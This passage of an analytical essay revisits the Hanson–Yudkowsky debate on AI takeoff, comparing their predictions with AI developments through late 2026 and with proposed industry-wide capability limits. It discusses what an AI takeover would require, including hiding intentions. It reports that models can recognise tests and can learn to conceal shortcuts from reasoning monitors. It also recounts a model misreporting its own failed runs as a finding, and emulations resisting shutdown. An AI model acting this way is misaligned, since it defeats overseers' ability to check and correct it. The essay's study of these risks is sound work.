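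The protection Hanson had in mind was modest. In *Two Visions Of Heritage* he wrote that future societies would not enforce a system that gave most income to a few "ancients" from an earlier age. They would probably enforce limited rights, for instance to land or sunlight, and a tiny fraction of their vast wealth would be plenty to live on. But this means AIs could discard some of the old owners' rights while keeping the rest of the law intact, which makes it harder to see why they would have to stop there. Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain how they would replace the old legal system, and he said only that he would consider writing a post about it. Even if Hanson is right that no project gets far ahead, people could still lose control.

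### From Jane Street to deep learning

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. According to the transcript in their book, the audience favoured the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards. The result is hardly evidence for either side, because twenty fewer people voted the second time and, as Hanson remarked, contrarians usually "win" such debates.

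The arguments were more specific than in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that the brain's basic design cannot be very complicated, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, to understand that design. The genome's size limits how much design a brain starts with, but not how much an adult has learned. Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's value lies in thousands of details, so few New Yorkers would move to a desert city with a better layout.

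They also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky said that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs. Hanson replied that companies also try to keep secrets, and that most of those secrets leak. Even if a team had thirty insights of its own, he argued, its rivals would have thirty others, so its net lead would stay small. He allowed that one team would be more likely to get ahead if only a single insight mattered.

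In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it was stronger than its predecessor and had a simpler architecture. One laboratory had built it without a market of specialised suppliers. In two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, without any AI having to improve its own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this and had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

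Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and he had never claimed it would be the last. Broad, practical software combines many tools in such intricate ways that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He thought the best evidence from artificial systems would come from those with a very wide range of abilities, once people had built some. His caution was reasonable because Go has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice games, but the result did show that accumulated human knowledge can be a weaker barrier than he had suggested.

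Two years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he described the same dispute as one about how "lumpy" progress is. If human-level AI takes two centuries on average but arrives in one lump at a random moment, the chance of its arriving next year is half a percent, which he thought high enough to justify preparing at once. If progress comes in many small steps, people will see it approaching. As evidence of small steps, he cited the record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement, and academic citations, only a modest share of which go to the most cited papers. He agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. AI Impacts recorded that he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence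 of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

Hanson also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That estimate now looks much too long, because the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. His claim that AI progress would not be very lumpy has held up better, since those doublings have been fairly steady and many developers have contributed to them.

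By 2021 Yudkowsky said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took, and by how much systems gained simply from more computing power. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He is right about the power of simple, general learning methods. But any rich company can buy computing power, so progress that depends on it gives a small team with a secret insight less of an advantage. Yudkowsky also conceded that AI might now stay at interesting levels short of superintelligence for a while before any foom, which leaves more room for the warning and reaction that Hanson expected.

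### What is a lead worth in late 2026?

Today's leading language models are mostly variants of one design, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. They learn from enormous amounts of text and other data. In a December 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalled once being asked whether he was using neural networks. He had answered "emphatically not", because he wanted to understand intelligence before building it. Developers got this far without that understanding. They also didn't take Lenat's route of typing in what people know, and feeding data into a general architecture turned out to be feasible. Hanson did expect AI to need a large inheritance of human knowledge, and models get it from what people have written. Yudkowsky had said at Jane Street that a capable AI would simply absorb that knowledge from the Internet.

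AI designs have converged much as Hanson predicted. As Yudkowsky predicted, developers still can't easily move individual pieces of what one model has learned into another, but they can train one model on another's answers. Some also publish a model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned, so anyone can copy all of it at once.

So far, events look most like the second row of the table, the path Yudkowsky thought less likely. Developers with partial insight have improved their models by using huge amounts of hardware, although AI now does part of the research. It remains open whether the same approach can take the models far beyond human ability, which Yudkowsky ruled out.

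One developer can be months ahead of another even when both use the same design, and a company that keeps its strongest model to itself hides part of its lead from outsiders.

How much such a lead matters depends on how fast AI ability grows. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for task length, the leader is 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as capable as its follower. Another three months of hidden lead would raise that to 3.2. If ability doubled every day, a three-month lead would make the leader 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, times as capable, and the follower would no longer matter.

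That last figure assumes that the follower stays three months behind while everything else speeds up. To hold the gap at 1.8 with ability doubling daily, the follower would have to match each advance within 20 hours. A rival could not do this if it had to build new data centres first, but one that already had similar hardware might need only the idea, which its own AIs could help put to work. Its chances would then depend on how well the leader kept its secrets and whether the lead came from one insight or hundreds.

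## Is ability one quantity, and could people or brain emulations keep watch?

A project with a long lead can overpower everyone else only if its AI is good at everything a takeover requires: getting money, breaking into computers, winning people over, building things and hiding its intentions until nobody can stop it. An AI that wrote superb code but misread people would fail at some point. The scenario therefore assumes that an AI that gets better at redesigning itself also gets better at everything else. This requires something like the single "smarts" number that Hanson doubted near the end of *Stuck In Throat*.

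### Toasters and test scores

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky explained why he expected this. He described each human ability as the final product of many specialised parts of the brain, which pass information along like production lines in an economy. A machine can beat people at chess without most of those parts, as Deep Blue did in its own inhuman way. But he doubted that anyone could build an AI that matched people at, say, biological research and nothing else. Research requires forming hypotheses, thinking abstractly and planning far ahead, and an AI that could do those things could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only one human-like skill to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

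Tests of language models largely support him. Researchers give many models the same tests and look for a common factor, a single number per model that best reproduces the table of scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five tests, compared with the 40 to 60 percent that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also supports a single general factor, though that factor did not fully explain the correlations between tests with similar content.

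Part of this pattern could arise because bigger models do better at everything. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which model size explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

A strong common factor shows that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but a model may still reach human level on some tests before others. Suppose the first model scores 90 in chess and 20 in law, and each new model gains ten points in both. One number then describes every model perfectly, yet a model could beat every human at chess while still being useless as a lawyer. The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that many popular tests measure the same thing, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between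 a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge.

Real work exposes weaknesses that the tests miss. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement.

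The ranking also changes from field to field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering.

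So Yudkowsky was right that human-like skills come in bundles, and Hanson was right that a single number for ability leaves out a lot. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) set the bar at matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He judged that Fable 5.2 almost clears it but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. An AI like this doesn't pass human level at a single moment, and people can see it become superhuman at some things while it still fails at others.

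How much protection this gives depends on where the weak spots are, and one is currently in research. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An AI that makes such mistakes still needs people to check its work. But an AI that outdid people at AI research could work on its own remaining weaknesses, and the unevenness might not last long then.

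### Slowing down to look

While an AI is still below human level in some respects, its makers have a chance to examine it. Hanson proposed this in more detail on 5 December 2008, in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*. He distinguished two worries about a race to build ems or AIs. The first was how the winners would treat the losers, and for this he suggested that rival groups buy shares in one another, an idea he took from the board game Imperial. The second was whether the new creatures would cooperate with their makers or rebel. Yudkowsky replied "without the tiniest trace of hesitation" that his concern was rebellion.

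Hanson then added a paragraph to his post, saying he thought the danger came mainly from the most overconfident project leaders. If all projects agreed the problem was very serious, they would isolate their creatures, test the creatures' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. He suggested prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, as a way to reach a consensus that overconfident leaders might believe.

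Yudkowsky agreed that overconfidence was part of the problem but said that testing could not solve it, because the context was "not i.i.d." (not independent and identically distributed). Statisticians can use a sample to predict later cases if both come from the same conditions, but an AI in a laboratory, weaker than the people watching it, is in very different conditions from an AI that nobody can stop. In the laboratory, an AI with almost any aim has a reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it.

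Yudkowsky also thought an AI would have to make a billion successive changes to itself without altering its final aims. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those aims, and nothing repairs the damage, the AI has only a 37 percent chance of keeping them through all billion changes. A 99 percent chance requires an error rate of about one in a hundred billion. Establishing that rate by testing alone would take some 300 billion trials without a failure, which is why he wanted proofs. The calculation applies better to an AI that continually edits itself than to today's practice, where developers train a new model every few months and can examine each one before they build the next.

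Hanson asked why testing and monitoring an AI through near-human levels should provide no useful evidence about its values later on. The thread in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book ends with that question. It deserved an answer, because even weak evidence can be useful. An AI's makers learn something important if it misbehaves in a test, but much less if it behaves well, because it may share their aims or may only have recognised the test.

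Slowing down also requires time to act. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor by pulling out a control rod a little at a time and measuring the radiation after every step. When the reaction sustained itself, each splitting atom caused 1.0006 further splits on average. The radiation doubled only every two minutes, because some of the neutrons came out late, and Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes. Yudkowsky wrote that in a plutonium accident that does not depend on the late neutrons, the output can double in a tenth of a second at the same ratio. The 14 doublings in Fermi's 28 minutes would then take 1.4 seconds.

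Fermi's experiment is also a good example of Hanson's proposal, because the team approached a dangerous threshold in small steps and stopped safely. But Fermi had calculated beforehand that the threshold lay between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. AI developers have no such calculation. When OpenAI published a graph of its models' progress in November 2026, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

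Current tests do catch some bad behaviour, but a model that passes them may still have aims its makers don't know about. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and Yudkowsky worried about this difference in context. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training can make this reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

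### A speed limit for the whole industry

Hanson's proposal depended on every project slowing down, because a project that slows alone gives up its lead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a way for developers to slow down together. As Kaplan (2026) summarises the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each developer would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he hoped the field would agree to such limits.

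Such limits need a measure of ability, which again raises the question of whether a single number can capture it. Pachocki proposed basing them on perplexity, along with other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's own curve of pretraining loss, which expresses the same quantity on another scale. But he objected that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

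According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, his figures show that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the number by changing how they train or test, and that a cap could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

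A cap on perplexity would probably still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall (with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent). If the best closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap could slow progress by about half at most.

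Kaplan would rather combine several measures: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It also announces a plan to place outside evaluators in the company. A limit on several abilities fits uneven models better than a limit on one number, but rivals may find it harder to agree on and check.

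These proposals include much of what Hanson recommended in 2008. They also reflect Yudkowsky's doubt, because a promise to wait until people can understand and monitor AI well enough implies that they can't yet.

### Ems as guards

Hanson's last question was whether faster brain emulations could track and manage a foom. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain would experience an hour as six weeks. If an AI doubled its ability every hour, the emulation would have six weeks between doublings to notice trouble and discuss it.

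This depends on ems arriving before powerful AI, as Hanson expected. Copying a brain requires good scans, good models of brain cells and a lot of computing power, but no theory of how intelligence works. The copy also has everything the original person learned, which mattered to Hanson because he thought AI would need an enormous amount of content.

In his post *Emulations Go Foom* (22 November 2008), Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would try to build brain emulations, or ems, once a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader's first ems would be expensive, and the project would cut corners to make them cheaper, checking each time that they stayed sane. He expected the savings to be large at first and then smaller. Eventually somebody would sell ems for less than human wages,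 and the world economy would settle into a faster rate of growth.

Carl Shulman replied the same day that emulation could itself cause a hard takeoff. Once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human one does to hire, the leading project can fill its computers with copies of its best researchers. He modeled this as ds/dt = h·e, where s is the research done so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Since e rises with s, better software makes room for more researchers, who improve the software further. He thought that steady growth would require a very particular relation between s and e, and that ten times the hardware would set off an explosion.

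The equation supports less than that. With h fixed, ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but whether growth then accelerates or fades still depends on how e responds to s. Still, if a project replaced a few thousand engineers with a few million copies, and research sped up in proportion, a doubling that had taken two years would take about 18 hours. Real research would speed up by less, because experiments take time and researchers get in one another's way.

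Hanson called Shulman's argument a basic economic confusion. An hour that an em spends on its owner's research is an hour the owner can't rent out, so using its own ems isn't really cheap for the owner, and rivals with money can invest in research too. Shulman answered that at first only the leader would know how to run ems cheaply, so it would earn a far higher return on research than anyone else. The outcome depends largely on whether the leader rents out its ems, which would let rivals hire them as researchers. If the leader keeps them to itself, the market that Hanson's argument relies on doesn't exist yet.

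Ems would have one advantage over an unfamiliar AI as guards, because their makers could start with people whose character they knew. In a comment, Shulman described how a government might choose loyal experts, test copies of them exhaustively, scan their digital brains directly and regularly restore them from old saved versions. An AI's makers can also test and save copies, but they have no trusted original to compare them with.

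But somebody would also have to keep the ems in order. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman imagined millions of programmers copied from one woman, Alice, and housed in a Google server farm. A new programming language makes them obsolete, so they can no longer pay for their hardware and Google will switch them off. Shulman asked whether they would accept this. If they resisted, the humans who own everything would be in danger. If their makers had enough control to make them accept it, someone could use the same control to build an army of ems and take over the world. Hanson replied that hunters could not have foreseen how farming life would work either, yet the few groups who took it up still won. His reply gives a reason to think an em economy might function, but it doesn't explain why the ems would protect anyone else.

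Yudkowsky doubted that ems could keep up with an AI. He argued that an em would inherit the tangled design that makes a human brain so hard to upgrade, and that this design suits ordinary processors badly, so an AI could run faster on the same hardware and also improve itself. He also doubted the efficiency gains Hanson expected, because anyone who could make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand enough to make it smarter as well. Hanson thought most of the early gains would come from leaving out detail that the first emulations had copied needlessly. But if Yudkowsky was right, the engineers who made Hanson's cheap, fast ems could also upgrade them, which would weaken Yudkowsky's own claim that ems would fall behind.

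AI came before brain emulation, and nobody is close to running a human mind on a computer. In 2024 neuroscientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 others published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram alone also does not show how strongly each connection works or how it changes as the brain learns.

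For now, only other AIs can think as fast as the AI they are watching. They could check each other's work faster than any person could, but their makers would first have to know what goals the watchers have. AI may eventually speed up brain scanning and modelling, but any resulting emulations will arrive after the first of the AIs Hanson hoped they would watch.
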